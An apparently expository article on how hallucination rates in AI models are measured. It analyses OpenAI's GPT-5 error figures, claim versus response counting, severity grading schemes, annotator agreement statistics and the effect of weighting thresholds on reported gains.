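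The share of responses with any error takes one more step. The chance that a single claim is correct is 1 − *p*. If errors occur independently of one another, the chance that all *n* claims in a response are correct is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table applies this formula with each model's average number of claims as *n*.

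| Estimated from OpenAI's figures | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per response | 7.8 | 6.5 (down 16%) | 8.8 | 7.5 (down 15%) |
| Errors per response | 1.01 | 0.63 (down 38%) | 1.12 | 0.34 (down 70%) |
| Responses with any error | 66% | 48% (down 27%) | 70% | 29% (down 58%) |

The share of responses with any error falls less than the number of errors does, because many of the older models' responses contain several errors. Taken literally, the launch announcement describes the last row, where the estimated reductions are 27% and 58% instead of 45% and 80%.

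The percentages in the last row are probably too high. Real responses vary in length, and errors may cluster in some of them. Both effects lower the share of responses with an error for a given number of errors. The relative reductions could be too high or too low, depending on whether the old or the new model's errors are more clustered.

The estimates also help explain why the two published error rates for gpt-5-thinking are almost the same, at 4.5% by claim and 4.8% by response. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) notes that claim-level error rates are far lower than response-level ones because most responses contain many claims. Here, counting by response raises the second rate, but leaving out minor errors lowers it again.

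### Shorter answers

Both new models make about 15% fewer claims per response than the models they replaced, which alone would lower the response-level rates. If GPT-4o kept its claim-level error rate of 12.9% but made only as many claims per response as gpt-5-main, then by the formula, the share of its responses with any error would fall from 66% to 59%. This is a relative reduction of about 10%, with no change in the reliability of each claim.

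Length can affect the claim-level rate too. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and checked the claims. About 94.5% were correct at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500. Shortening the biographies from about 500 words to 100 therefore cuts the error rate from 9.5% to 5.5%, or by 42%, without changing the model. The effect was smaller for descriptions of things other than people, where the share of correct claims fell from 98.1% to 96.9% as length increased.

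Their explanation is that a model uses the facts it knows best first and then has to use ones it knows less well. GPT-4o's accuracy fell less when it covered several topics in a long response than when it kept writing about one. The effect of length is probably small in OpenAI's comparison, since the difference in length is much less than fivefold.

*HalluHard* (2026), a test of hallucinations over several turns of conversation, reduces the influence of length by drawing five claims at random from each response, so a long answer adds no more claims to the count than a medium-length one. But sampling can't fully correct for a model that limits itself to claims it is likely to get right.

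On average, gpt-5-main also gave 0.9 fewer correct claims per response than GPT-4o, and OpenAI's figures do not show whether the missing claims were padding or facts that users needed.

### Why severity cannot take all the credit

The 26% reduction is for claims with any error, while the 44% reduction is for responses with a major error, so both the unit and the severity threshold differ. The same is true of the 65% and 78% reductions for gpt-5-thinking.

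Changing the unit can change how models rank even when severity plays no part. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five models for computer code and counted how often they named software packages that do not exist. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest error rate of the five per package mentioned, at 5.02%, but the lowest per response, at 2.15%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate per package, at 3.63%, but its rate per response, 2.34%, was slightly higher than GPT-5.4-mini's. The reversal occurs mainly because GPT-5.4-mini declined to answer or gave no usable code for 31.5% of prompts, and those responses contain no packages to get wrong. Leaving them out raises its rate per response to about 3.1%, against 2.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

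The GPT-5 figures allow a rough estimate of how much difference it makes to count responses instead of claims. If major errors also occur independently, the 20.6% of GPT-4o's responses with a major error implies that about 23% of its false claims were major. If the same share of gpt-5-main's false claims were major, about 13.3% of its responses would contain a major error, a relative reduction of 35%. On this estimate, about half of the gap between the 26% and 44% reductions comes from the change of unit, including the effect of shorter responses. The rest could come from a smaller share of false claims being major.

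For gpt-5-thinking, the same calculation gives a 67% reduction, slightly above the 65% at claim level and well below the published 78%. A real shift away from major errors seems more likely for this model.

Clustering of false claims within responses could explain some or all of what remains. If 100 responses make ten claims each and 100 of those claims are false, the claim-level error rate is 10%. The share of responses containing an error would be 100% if each response had one false claim, but only 10% if all the false claims were in ten responses.

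A little clustering would account for the rest of the gap for gpt-5-main. With the mix of errors held constant, GPT-4o would average about 1.1 major errors in each response that has any. If gpt-5-main averaged about 1.2, that would produce its published 11.6% without any change in how serious its errors were. For gpt-5-thinking, the average would have to be about 1.5, which is a larger difference to attribute to clustering.

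The evidence is mixed on whether errors cluster. Zhao and colleagues found that a false claim in a biography made the next claim only slightly more likely to be false, with a correlation of about 0.1, and that the effect soon disappeared. But they did not test whether some prompts produce many more errors than others, which would also concentrate errors in fewer responses.

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, found stronger clustering of errors when they asked three AI tools questions using a collection of documents about TikTok. Twelve of the 40 responses contained hallucinations, about 36 in total. If those errors had been spread randomly across the responses, nearly 60% would have contained at least one, instead of 30%. This is only weak evidence about errors in ordinary ChatGPT answers, because the sample is small, one person judged every response, and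 many of the errors were unsupported interpretations of a document.

Separating these causes would require a table showing, for each model, how many responses had each combination of total claims, minor errors and major errors. Readers could use it to compare the share of claims with major errors and the share of responses with any error, match responses of equal length, and see how far errors clustered in the same responses. Without that table, and without assuming that errors are independent, the published figures only show that between 21% and 100% of GPT-4o's responses had at least one error, and between 12% and 63% of gpt-5-main's did. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) uses the same two measures.

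*KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of models' factual knowledge, includes part of such a table, giving the share of responses with zero, one, two or three false facts. Smaller models gave two or three false facts in 53% of responses, compared with 19% for larger commercial models. About 40% of the larger models' responses still had exactly one. A single average would not show that most of the larger models' faulty responses contain only one error, which a user may find harder to notice among true facts.

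### A much smaller gain on SimpleQA

OpenAI found much less improvement on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of the questions wrongly, compared with 46% for o3, a relative reduction of 13%. It answered 55% correctly, compared with 54% for o3. It declined to answer the remaining 5%, while o3 answered every question, so most of the fall in errors came from abstentions. The faster gpt-5-main improved on GPT-4o by a similar amount, from 52% wrong to 47%.

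Each SimpleQA response gives one short answer, so counting by claim or by response makes essentially no difference, and the score has no severity threshold. The difference between the SimpleQA result and the 65% reduction in the ChatGPT evaluation must therefore come mainly from the questions and the conditions. Browsing alone may not explain it, although the models could search the web in only one of the two tests. When OpenAI tested gpt-5-thinking on the LongFact and FActScore prompts, which ask for long answers, it made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, both with browsing and without it.

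A more likely reason is that the model can choose which facts to include in a long answer. When it describes a person, it can include the facts it can recall reliably and leave out others. Each SimpleQA question is about one particular fact, which the model has to supply unless it abstains. The 13% reduction is probably a better guide than the 65% or the 78% for a user who wants a specific, obscure fact and has search turned off.

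## Who decides that an error is serious

The 75% agreement between people and OpenAI's grader concerned only whether claims were true. Severity is harder to check. Graders can look up the maximum dose of a drug, but they can't look up how serious it is to get a launch date wrong. They need a rule for ranking errors, and the ranking depends on the rule.

### Four bases for a grade

Most severity scales are based on some mix of how far the claim is from the truth, how much it matters to the user's question, how likely a reader is to believe it, and how much harm it would cause if the reader acted on it.

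Suppose a user asks what Americans call paracetamol and gets an answer with three errors. It gives the name as ibuprofen, which is a different painkiller. It dates the launch of Tylenol to 1956 instead of 1955. It also omits a decimal point, giving the daily maximum as 400 grams instead of 4.00 grams. The table ranks the errors on each basis, with 1 as the most serious.

| Error | Distance from the truth | Importance to the question | Chance a reader believes it | Harm if the reader acts |
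|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ibuprofen" | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| "1956" | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| "400 grams" | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The wrong dose ranks as the most serious error, the second or the least, depending on how seriousness is judged. A dose of 400 grams would kill anyone who took it, but that is 800 ordinary tablets, and hardly anyone would mistake it for a real limit. A stated maximum of 8 grams is much closer to the truth but more dangerous in practice, because a reader might follow it.

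Distance is easy to compute for numbers and hard to define for anything else. There is no natural scale on which ibuprofen is further from acetaminophen than 1956 is from 1955. A grader can judge importance from the question alone, as VITAL does. Belief and harm both require a prediction about people, and a grader who wants a single number can combine them in the way that risk assessors usually do:

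expected harm = chance that a reader believes the claim and acts on it × harm that follows

Many scales combine several bases for judging seriousness with no stated rule. On the Errorquake scale, for instance, the lowest grades depend mainly on how far a claim is from the truth, and the higher ones on importance and the risk of misleading a reader.

### Minor, major and critical errors in translation

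Translators were grading errors by severity long before anyone did so for chatbots. Their main framework, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), dates from 2014. A reviewer marks the words that contain an error, assigns the error a type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and then gives it a severity. W3C's *MQM Terminology*, a glossary for the framework, defines severity by "the effect of the error on the usability of the text", which is closest to the fourth basis. MQM guidance in *Preliminary Stage* sets default weights of 0 for a neutral remark, 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for the top grade, usually called critical. With those defaults, and equal weights for all error types:

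penalty = minor errors + (5 × major errors) + (25 × critical errors)

Other users of the same three labels weight them differently. The European Parliament's *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024) multiplies minor errors by 50, major errors by 150 and critical errors by 1,500. If one translation has four minor errors and another has a single major error, the MQM defaults give penalties of 4 and 5, so the first scores better. The Parliament's weights give 200 and 150, so the second scores better, even when reviewers agree on the severity of every error.

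The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) uses only the minor and major grades. According to *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), WMT annotators can give either grade to almost any type of error, but text that does not translate the original at all is always major.

In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) argue that two grades, minor and major, are too few because many errors clearly fall between them. They compared three gradings of English texts translated into Russian by seven machine systems and one human translator. WMT's annotators had used a simplified form of MQM. An in-house group of Russian speakers with strong English followed nearly the same procedure. Thirteen professional translators used a new five-point scale, on which Popov and colleagues count grades 4 and 5 as major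 and grades 2 and 3 as minor.

| Graders | Median time per passage | Errors per passage | Major | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT annotators | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| In-house group | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 1.68 | 1.66 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 1.74 | 2.59 |

The in-house group found more than seven times as many major errors as the WMT annotators, although their instructions were almost the same. Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of annotators may matter more than the choice of method. The professionals found about as many major errors as the in-house group but over 50% more minor ones, which suggests that extra care mostly reveals minor errors.

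The ranking of the translations also changed. By penalty score, the WMT annotators ranked the human translation first, the in-house group ranked it fourth and the professionals ranked it third, although some of the gaps between neighbouring translations in the first two groups' rankings were not statistically significant.

The number of major errors also depends heavily on whether a 3, the middle grade on the five-point scale, counts as minor or major. The professionals graded 1.25 errors per passage as a 3. Counting those errors as major instead of minor would raise the number of major errors per passage from 1.74 to 2.99, or by 72%.

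### Measuring whether graders agree

Similar averages don't show that two graders would give the same error the same grade. The simplest test is to count how often they do, but graders who use one label most of the time will agree often by luck. Researchers therefore use a statistic called kappa, which removes the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

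A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. If two graders each call 90% of errors minor and 10% major, by chance they would both say "minor" 81% of the time and both say "major" 1% of the time, for an expected agreement of 82%. If they actually agree on 90% of errors, kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or only 0.44. By a common rule of thumb, values between 0.61 and 0.80 count as substantial agreement. Cohen's kappa compares two graders, and Fleiss' kappa handles more.

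A measure of agreement between annotators covers only the judgement it was calculated for. *Translating Under Pressure* (2026), a study of translation for emergencies, used the MQM severity weights of 0, 1, 5 and 25 and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 on the first 100 passages for spotting accuracy errors, the most common type. Two annotators can both mark a mistranslation and still disagree about whether it is minor or critical, which changes the penalty by 24 points.

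### Hallucinations that a reader might welcome

Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, graded errors by whether a reader would mind them. They studied summaries, and counted as a hallucination anything that the summarized passage did not support, even if it was true. Their annotators sorted these hallucinations into three groups:

- A benign hallucination is clearly absent from the passage, but common knowledge or logic supports it, and a reader finds it acceptable or even welcome.
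- A questionable one is a borderline case, where the answer may depend on whom you ask.
- An unwanted one contradicts the passage, or adds something that is neither in the passage nor true.

Ten models each summarized the same 75 passages. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, labelled the 750 summaries, with two or three people on each. Each summary received the worst label that an annotator gave to any part of it. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa and works when the number of annotators varies.

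Agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, was 0.75 for the labels "consistent" and "unwanted" alone, and 0.68 with "benign" as a third label. With "questionable" as the third label instead, and benign cases grouped with the consistent ones, it was 0.58. Even these figures overstate how well graders working alone would agree, because the annotators first worked separately and then met to discuss their disagreements. Before those discussions, agreement was sometimes no better than chance.

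The labels also mix seriousness with uncertainty. Bao and colleagues rank "questionable" as worse than "benign", but "questionable" means there is doubt about whether the text contains a hallucination at all. Many benign hallucinations are true statements, so a test that checks claims against the world would not count them as factual errors.

Where the line falls makes a large difference to some models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B tied for third place when only unwanted hallucinations counted, with 48% of summaries affected. When all three labels counted, the rate was 68% for Llama and 83% for Claude, which dropped to seventh. In about a fifth of Claude's summaries, the worst label was benign. (All these rates are high because Bao and colleagues deliberately chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed.)

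### Grading belief and harm separately

An error can be serious because people will believe it or because of what they would do next, and a single grade doesn't separate the two. *Beyond Truth Discovery* (Yao, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) separates them in a study of false claims about disasters. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to extract false claims from Reddit posts about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024 and the California wildfires of 2025. Three trained annotators graded 300 claims from each set as high or low on two scales.

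To judge believability, the annotators asked whether the claim resembled ordinary disaster news or depended on something like a secret operation. To judge harmfulness, they had to assume that people already believed the claim and ask whether that belief could plausibly affect evacuation, medical care, access to aid or other aspects of safety.

A false report that Hurricane Milton had flooded Disney World is believable but does little harm. A claim that the storm had exposed trafficking tunnels under the park could do harm, but few people would believe it. The worst errors are both believable and harmful, such as the claim that the $750 in federal aid offered to survivors was a loan, which could stop people from applying.

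The table shows how much the annotators agreed with one another. The last column compares GPT-5.1, given the rubric and some graded examples, with the majority of the three annotators.

| Judgement | Disaster | All three annotators agreed | Fleiss' kappa among annotators | GPT-5.1's kappa with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is false | Hurricanes | 98% | 0.67 | – |
| | Wildfires | 99.7% | 0.80 | – |
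| Believability | Hurricanes | 79% | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| | Wildfires | 84% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Harmfulness | Hurricanes | 82% | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| | Wildfires | 76% | 0.62 | 0.45 |

The first row shows why kappa should be read alongside the raw percentage. When judging truth, the annotators were unanimous on 98% of the hurricane claims, yet kappa is lower than for believability, where they were unanimous on 79%. Nearly every claim in the sample was false, so chance alone would have produced almost complete agreement. Despite the lower kappa, the annotators disagreed about truth far less often than about severity.

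These figures are good for a subjective judgement, but partly because Yao and colleagues kept the scales simple. A rumour that delays an aid payment and one that keeps a family in the path of a fire can both rate as "high" harm. A finer scale would separate them, but annotators would probably agree less often. The believability grades are also the annotators' estimates, since nobody asked people in the disaster areas what they believed.

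### Models as graders of severity

GPT-5.1 was much better at recognizing false claims than at judging how harmful they were. People confirmed that 98% of the hurricane claims and 99% of the wildfire claims it had extracted as false were indeed false, although these figures do not cover false claims it missed. When it rated harm as high or low, it matched the majority of annotators only 72% of the time across the two disasters. When it sorted claims into four categories by harm and believability, it put 67% in the right category, for a kappa of 0.55.

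GPT-5.1 fell short only on harm. On believability, it agreed with the majority at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another. This comparison slightly favors the model because a majority verdict is less erratic than one person's, so the shortfall on harm is stronger evidence of a weakness. General ability does not seem to fully explain the shortfall. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model that did far worse on believability, scored slightly higher than GPT-5.1 on harm across the two disasters, with a kappa of 0.51 compared with 0.48.

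Giving GPT-5.1 examples graded by people raised its kappa for the four categories from 0.49 to 0.55, but asking it to explain its reasoning did not help. Newer models may do better. Still, a developer that uses a model to separate major errors from minor ones needs to test it on that task, because a model's accuracy in finding false claims poorly predicts how well it judges their seriousness.

FaithBench gives a further reason for caution, because a detector's misses can't be assumed to be trivial. Bao and colleagues tested whether automatic detectors could separate summaries with unwanted or questionable hallucinations from those that were consistent or benign. The best detector had a balanced accuracy of 62%, where guessing gives 50%. For nine of 13 detectors, more than 70% of the mistakes were unwanted hallucinations that the detector had labelled consistent. These results partly reflect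 the design, since the summaries were chosen to be hard and over half contained an unwanted hallucination.

Mistaking minor errors for major ones can hide progress, just as mistaking true claims for false ones can. For example, a new model might make 5 major errors where the old one made 10, while both make 90 minor ones. A grader that catches every major error but also labels a tenth of the minor ones as major will report a fall from 19 major errors to 14, or 26%, when the true fall is 50%.

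### Journalists grade AI answers about the news

The largest public example of a severity threshold comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 real audience questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected 2,709 usable answers in 14 languages in May and June 2025.

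A total of 271 journalists from the same broadcasters graded the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorializing and context as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. For accuracy, "some issues" meant minor inaccuracies that would not materially mislead the reader, and "significant issues" meant inaccuracies that could.

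The journalists found a significant issue in 45% of answers and an issue of any size in 81%. Most of the significant issues were not factual errors. The most common problem was sourcing, which had significant issues in 31% of answers, for example because the cited page did not support the claim. Accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations, was a significant issue in 20% of answers, and missing context in 14%. The headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), described the 45% as misrepresentation, which many readers would take to mean factual errors.

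The published counts make it possible to apply both thresholds to factual accuracy alone. The table leaves out the separate question about quotations.

| Assistant | Significant accuracy issue | Any accuracy issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 14% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 46% |
| Copilot | 18% | 45% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 51% |
| All four | 17% | 48% |

Gemini has the lowest rate of significant issues but the second-highest rate of issues overall, while Copilot has the lowest rate overall but is third on significant issues. The differences are modest, and when quotations are also counted, all four assistants have significant issues in 18% to 22% of answers. Still, a company could truthfully advertise either Gemini or Copilot as the most accurate of the four.

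#### Who the graders were

Journalists are well placed to spot errors in news, but they judge whether an error is "significant" by their profession's standards. One ChatGPT answer concerned Peter Sullivan, a British man whose murder conviction a court had quashed after 38 years. It said that the police had reopened their investigation after he was cleared, but they had done so while his appeal was under way. The timing was only slightly wrong, and the error would harm few readers. The BBC's grader nevertheless called it "materially unfair to Merseyside Police" and expected it to lead to an editorial complaint. A scale based only on the reader's actions would not count this harm, because it falls on someone other than the reader.

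The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since they are campaigning for AI companies to answer for how they use news. Hiding the assistants' names keeps journalists from favouring one of the four, but they may still be inclined to grade all of them strictly. However, project teams at each broadcaster checked whether the evidence supported every significant rating. They don't describe a similar check on answers rated less severely, so the review was more likely to lower the 45% figure than to raise it. The EBU and BBC don't publish how often two journalists gave the same answer the same grade.

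#### Whether a later round showed improvement

The BBC had run a smaller study on its own, collecting answers in December 2024. Research Live's *BBC research finds 'significant issues' over accuracy of AI responses* reported that 51% of those answers had a significant issue and 91% had at least some issue. Comparing these figures with the later 45% and 81% would be misleading, because the second round added 21 other broadcasters and many more languages.

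The EBU and BBC instead compared the BBC's own answers in the two rounds, 362 in the first and 237 in the second. The share of answers with a significant issue of any type fell from 51% to 37%, a relative reduction of 27%. They did not report the same comparison for all issues, regardless of severity, so it is unclear whether the assistants made fewer mistakes or only milder ones.

Significant accuracy issues fell less, from 31% to 25%. In samples of this size, a six-point drop could easily be due to chance. Gemini improved from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. Much of the overall gain came from other criteria, such as separating opinion from fact, where failures fell from 12% to 3%.

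The test conditions also changed between rounds. The BBC tested mostly paid versions of the assistants in the first round and free ones in the second, which would tend to hide progress. But the second set of questions was less likely to include fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants, and that would tend to exaggerate progress. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 results in July 2026.

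### Does harm depend on the text or on the reader?

The journalists knew what to look for and could check each answer, which may not be true of an ordinary user. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) argues that error labels describe only how a text relates to a reference, whereas harm depends on how it relates to a reader. A cautiously worded falsehood that a user notices and ignores may get the same label as a confident one that the user acts on. By this argument, no one can grade the 8-gram dose from the text alone, because a pharmacist would dismiss it but a feverish person looking for quick relief might not.

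In the System Hallucination Scale, a user rates ten statements about a model's answers, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The statements cover factual accuracy, sources, logical coherence, deceptive presentation and how well the model responds to correction. The ratings combine into a score between −1 and +1, where a higher score means the user found the model more reliable.

In a trial, 193 people tried to provoke hallucinations with prompts of their own and then filled in the scale. They gave an average of 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for being able to verify sources and 0.09 for presentation that did not deceive. So these users worried less about mistakes than about being unable to detect them. The ten ratings were consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87, but that statistic measures whether one person's answers to related statements are consistent, not whether different people agree.

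However, a benchmark needs its labels fixed in advance. A comparison of an old model with a new one is fair only if the same error gets the same grade in both, whoever is reading. Users' ratings can also be misleading, because someone who doesn't notice an error will rate the answer as accurate. The most convincing falsehoods would therefore lower the score the least. Müller and colleagues point out that citing sources may raise users' trust more than it raises reliability, because a citation is easier to display than to check. They also say that their scale doesn't detect hallucinations, and that they have not yet compared it with any objective measure of them.

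Fixed labels can still take the reader into account. Yao and colleagues told annotators to assume that people already believed the claim. The EBU and BBC similarly asked whether an answer gave a non-expert enough context. A rubric for medical questions could tell graders to assume that the reader is an adult with no training who will follow the advice without checking it. Under that rule, 8 grams would always be a serious error, even if a particular user would have caught it.

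The choice of reader is still a judgement, and studies of real users could inform it. Before testing any models, an evaluator could show a sample of errors to people likely to encounter them, record which errors they noticed and what they would have done, and use the results to set the grades. The evaluator would then use the same grades for the old and new models.

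## How thresholds and weights change the reported gain

After graders rate the severity of each error, the evaluator combines the ratings into one number. The same errors can look like an improvement or a decline, depending on the threshold or weights the evaluator chooses.

### The weighted gain as an average

Number the severity classes k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and define three quantities for each:

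- r_k is the old model's error rate in the class, for example major errors per 1,000 claims.
- w_k is the severity weight of the class, which is zero or more.
- g_k is the relative reduction in the class from the old model to the new one. It is negative if the new model makes more errors of that severity.

The old model's weighted total is the sum of w_k × r_k over all classes. The new model's error rate in class k is r_k × (1 − g_k), so its weighted total is the sum of w_k × r_k × (1 − g_k). The difference between the totals is the sum of w_k × r_k × g_k. Dividing that by the old total gives the weighted gain, G:

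G = (s_1 × g_1) + (s_2 × g_2) + (s_3 × g_3) + …

s_k = (w_k × r_k) ÷ (the sum of w × r over all classes)

Here s_k is class k's share of the old model's weighted errors. The shares add up to 1 and none is negative, so G is a weighted average of the class gains and lies between the smallest and the largest.

A threshold is a weighting scheme in which every weight is 0 or 1. An unweighted count gives every class of error a weight of 1, so the most common class has the most influence. If most errors are minor, the headline percentage mainly reflects minor errors.

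If errors fell in every class, the weighted total falls whatever the weights, and if they fell by the same share in every class, the total falls by that share too. The weights can decide whether the result is a gain or a loss only when some classes improved and others got worse.

Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes both totals but not the gain, so the totals are hard to interpret on their own. *ERRORQUAKE*'s grades run up to 4, while *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026), a study of text recognition, uses severities between 0 and 1. For one line of text with six wrong characters out of 35, weighting by those severities lowers the error rate from 17.1% to 5.4%. A developer that switched from a plain count to weights like these between two releases would report a much lower rate even if nothing had improved.

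The class gain g_k is undefined if the old model made no errors in a class and the new one makes some. The overall gain can then be lower than the gain in every other class. The formula also requires all error rates to use the same unit. OpenAI's 26% and 44% reductions for GPT-5 cannot serve as class gains because the first is measured by claim and the second by response.

### An example where the weight decides the result

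Suppose an old model makes 80 minor and 20 major errors per 1,000 claims, and a new one makes 50 minor and 24 major errors. Minor errors fall by 37.5% and major errors rise by 20%.

| How the evaluator counts | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor errors only | 80 | 50 | down 37.5% |
| All errors equally | 100 | 74 | down 26% |
| A major error counts as 3 minor ones | 140 | 122 | down 12.9% |
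| A major error counts as 5 | 180 | 170 | down 5.6% |
| A major error counts as 7.5 | 230 | 230 | no change |
| A major error counts as 10 | 280 | 290 | up 3.6% |
| Major errors only | 20 | 24 | up 20% |

With weights of 1 and 5, minor errors make up 44% of the old model's weighted total and major errors make up 56%. The gain is 0.44 × 37.5% minus 0.56 × 20%, or 5.6%. Five is also the default MQM weight for a major error in translation. The European Parliament's ratio of three to one would more than double the gain.

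The weight at which the two models tie is the break-even weight:

break-even weight = fall in minor errors ÷ rise in major errors = 30 ÷ 4 = 7.5

Anyone who thinks a major error is more than 7.5 times as bad as a minor one should consider the new model less reliable. Deciding whether the weight is above 7.5 may be easier than choosing an exact weight. Someone who thinks a dangerous dose is at least 50 times as bad as a wrong launch date does not need to decide between 50 and 500.

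With more than two classes, the bounds on the weighted gain can be tighter than the range of class gains if weights never decrease as errors become more serious. Such weights are a sum of thresholds. For example, weights of 1, 3 and 9 count every error once, add 2 for each error in the top two classes, and add another 6 for each error in the top class. The weighted gain is then an average of the gains at the three thresholds, so it lies between the smallest and the largest. In the two-class example, it must lie between a 26% fall and a 20% rise.

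If a developer published the reduction at every threshold, readers could work out the best and worst result under any sensible weights, and the developer would not have to defend a particular set of weights.

### Why rare errors give wide intervals

The 20% rise in major errors amounts to four extra errors per 1,000 claims. If the evaluator checked only 1,000 claims from each model, luck could easily account for it. When the two samples are the same size and errors are fairly rare and independent, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the new error rate divided by the old one is:

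(b ÷ a) × e^(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

Here a and b are the numbers of errors that the evaluator counted for the old and new models. The width depends on those counts, so having many correct claims does little to narrow it. For a weighted total, 1/a becomes the sum over error classes of w² × the number of errors, divided by the square of the weighted total, and 1/b changes in the same way. Because the weights are squared, a few heavily weighted errors can add a lot of noise.

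The table applies this to the example, assuming that the observed rates stay the same as the sample grows.

| Claims checked per model | All errors (down 26%) | Weights of 1 and 5 (down 5.6%) | Major errors (up 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | down 45% to no change | down 36% to up 40% | down 34% to up 117% |
| 10,000 | down 33% to down 19% | down 17% to up 7% | down 1% to up 45% |
| 100,000 | down 28% to down 24% | down 9% to down 2% | up 13% to up 27% |

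At 10,000 claims, the fall in all errors is clear, but the sample is slightly too small to establish that major errors rose. An evaluator would need to check about 22,000 claims per model for an 80% chance of detecting a true 20% rise. If errors cluster in particular responses, the intervals are wider and the sample must be larger.

A count of zero also leaves a lot of uncertainty. If an evaluator finds no errors of some grade in n independent checks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n at 95% confidence. For example, finding no fatal drug doses in 3,000 answers is consistent with a true rate of about one in 1,000.

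### How much severity differs between models

*ERRORQUAKE* tests whether models with similar error rates make equally serious errors. Its author, Jason Wang, put 10,000 questions in eight subjects, including law and finance, to 21 open-weight models. A language model wrote the questions, some of which were meant to provoke invented answers. Two other models graded each response on the nine-level scale. If their grades were within a point of each other, Wang averaged them. Otherwise, a third model also graded the response, and Wang took the median. The tested models made errors in 50% to 66% of their responses.

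To describe how serious each model's errors were, Wang borrowed a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log₁₀(number of errors of grade m or above) = a − b × m

The slope b describes how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. If b is 1, errors of grade 3 and above are a tenth as common as those of grade 2 and above. If b is 0.5, they are about a third as common. A model with a small b has a heavy severity tail. Wang fits the slope only to errors above a cutoff, which a statistical procedure selects separately for each model.

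Of the 210 possible pairs of models, 31 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but slopes with non-overlapping 95% intervals, based on the model judges' grades. Wang also reports 85 such pairs from "human-consensus scoring" of 186,521 responses, although the three people in the validation study graded only 519.

#### A heavier tail without more severe errors

Wang's main example compares DeepSeek-V3.2 (slope 0.655) with Ministral-14B (slope 1.122). The table gives errors per 1,000 questions at each threshold, based on a subset of about 4,000 questions.

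| Errors counted | Ministral-14B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 586 | 587 | almost none |
| Grade 1.5 or above | 208 | 150 | 28% fewer |
| Grade 2.0 or above | 100 | 69 | 31% fewer |
| Grade 2.5 or above | 18.3 | 11.0 | 40% fewer |
| Grade 3.0 or above | 4.3 | 4.3 | none |
| Grade 3.5 or above | 0.8 | 0.5 | 33% fewer |

DeepSeek-V3.2 has the heavier tail, but it makes no more errors than Ministral-14B at any of the higher thresholds and clearly fewer at the middle ones. The slopes differ partly because they were fitted to different parts of the scale. On the full set of questions, the fit starts at grade 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and at 2.5 for Ministral-14B.

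The identical rates at 3.0 are also imprecise. Each comes from about 17 responses, so one model's true rate could be roughly half or double the other's. The last row has even fewer responses, three for one model and two for the other.

The error counts are better evidence that severity varies between models with similar error rates. Wang compared the number of errors graded 3.0 or above in each matched pair and found a significant difference in 58 pairs, after correcting for the number of comparisons. Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-Small-24B had error rates of 55.8% and 56.4% on the full set, but Gemma made 371 errors graded 3.0 or above and Mistral made 41. The two models therefore look about equal if all errors count the same, but Gemma has nine times as many errors as Mistral if only those graded 3.0 or above count.

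#### Larger models and severe errors

Wang also reports that larger dense models (those that use all their parameters for every word) have heavier severity tails. The correlation between size and slope is −0.86 across 11 models on human-validated data and −0.56 across 14 models on the model judges' grades. A reader might conclude that larger models make fewer but more dangerous errors.

The counts do not support that conclusion. In the 4,000-question subset, dense models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made errors of grade 3.0 or above on 1.0% to 6.3% of questions, compared with 0.4% to 1.0% for larger ones. Such errors also made up 1.6% to 16% of the smaller models' errors, compared with 0.6% to 1.5% of the larger models' errors. The larger models' heavier tails mean only that, above the cutoff, their errors become less frequent more slowly as the grade rises.

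The correlation also depends on the cutoff. It changes from −0.56 to +0.84 with a cutoff of 1.5 for every model, and to +0.79 with a cutoff of 0.5. Wang reports these reversals and argues that the positive correlations reflect ordinary errors and the negative ones reflect the most serious errors.

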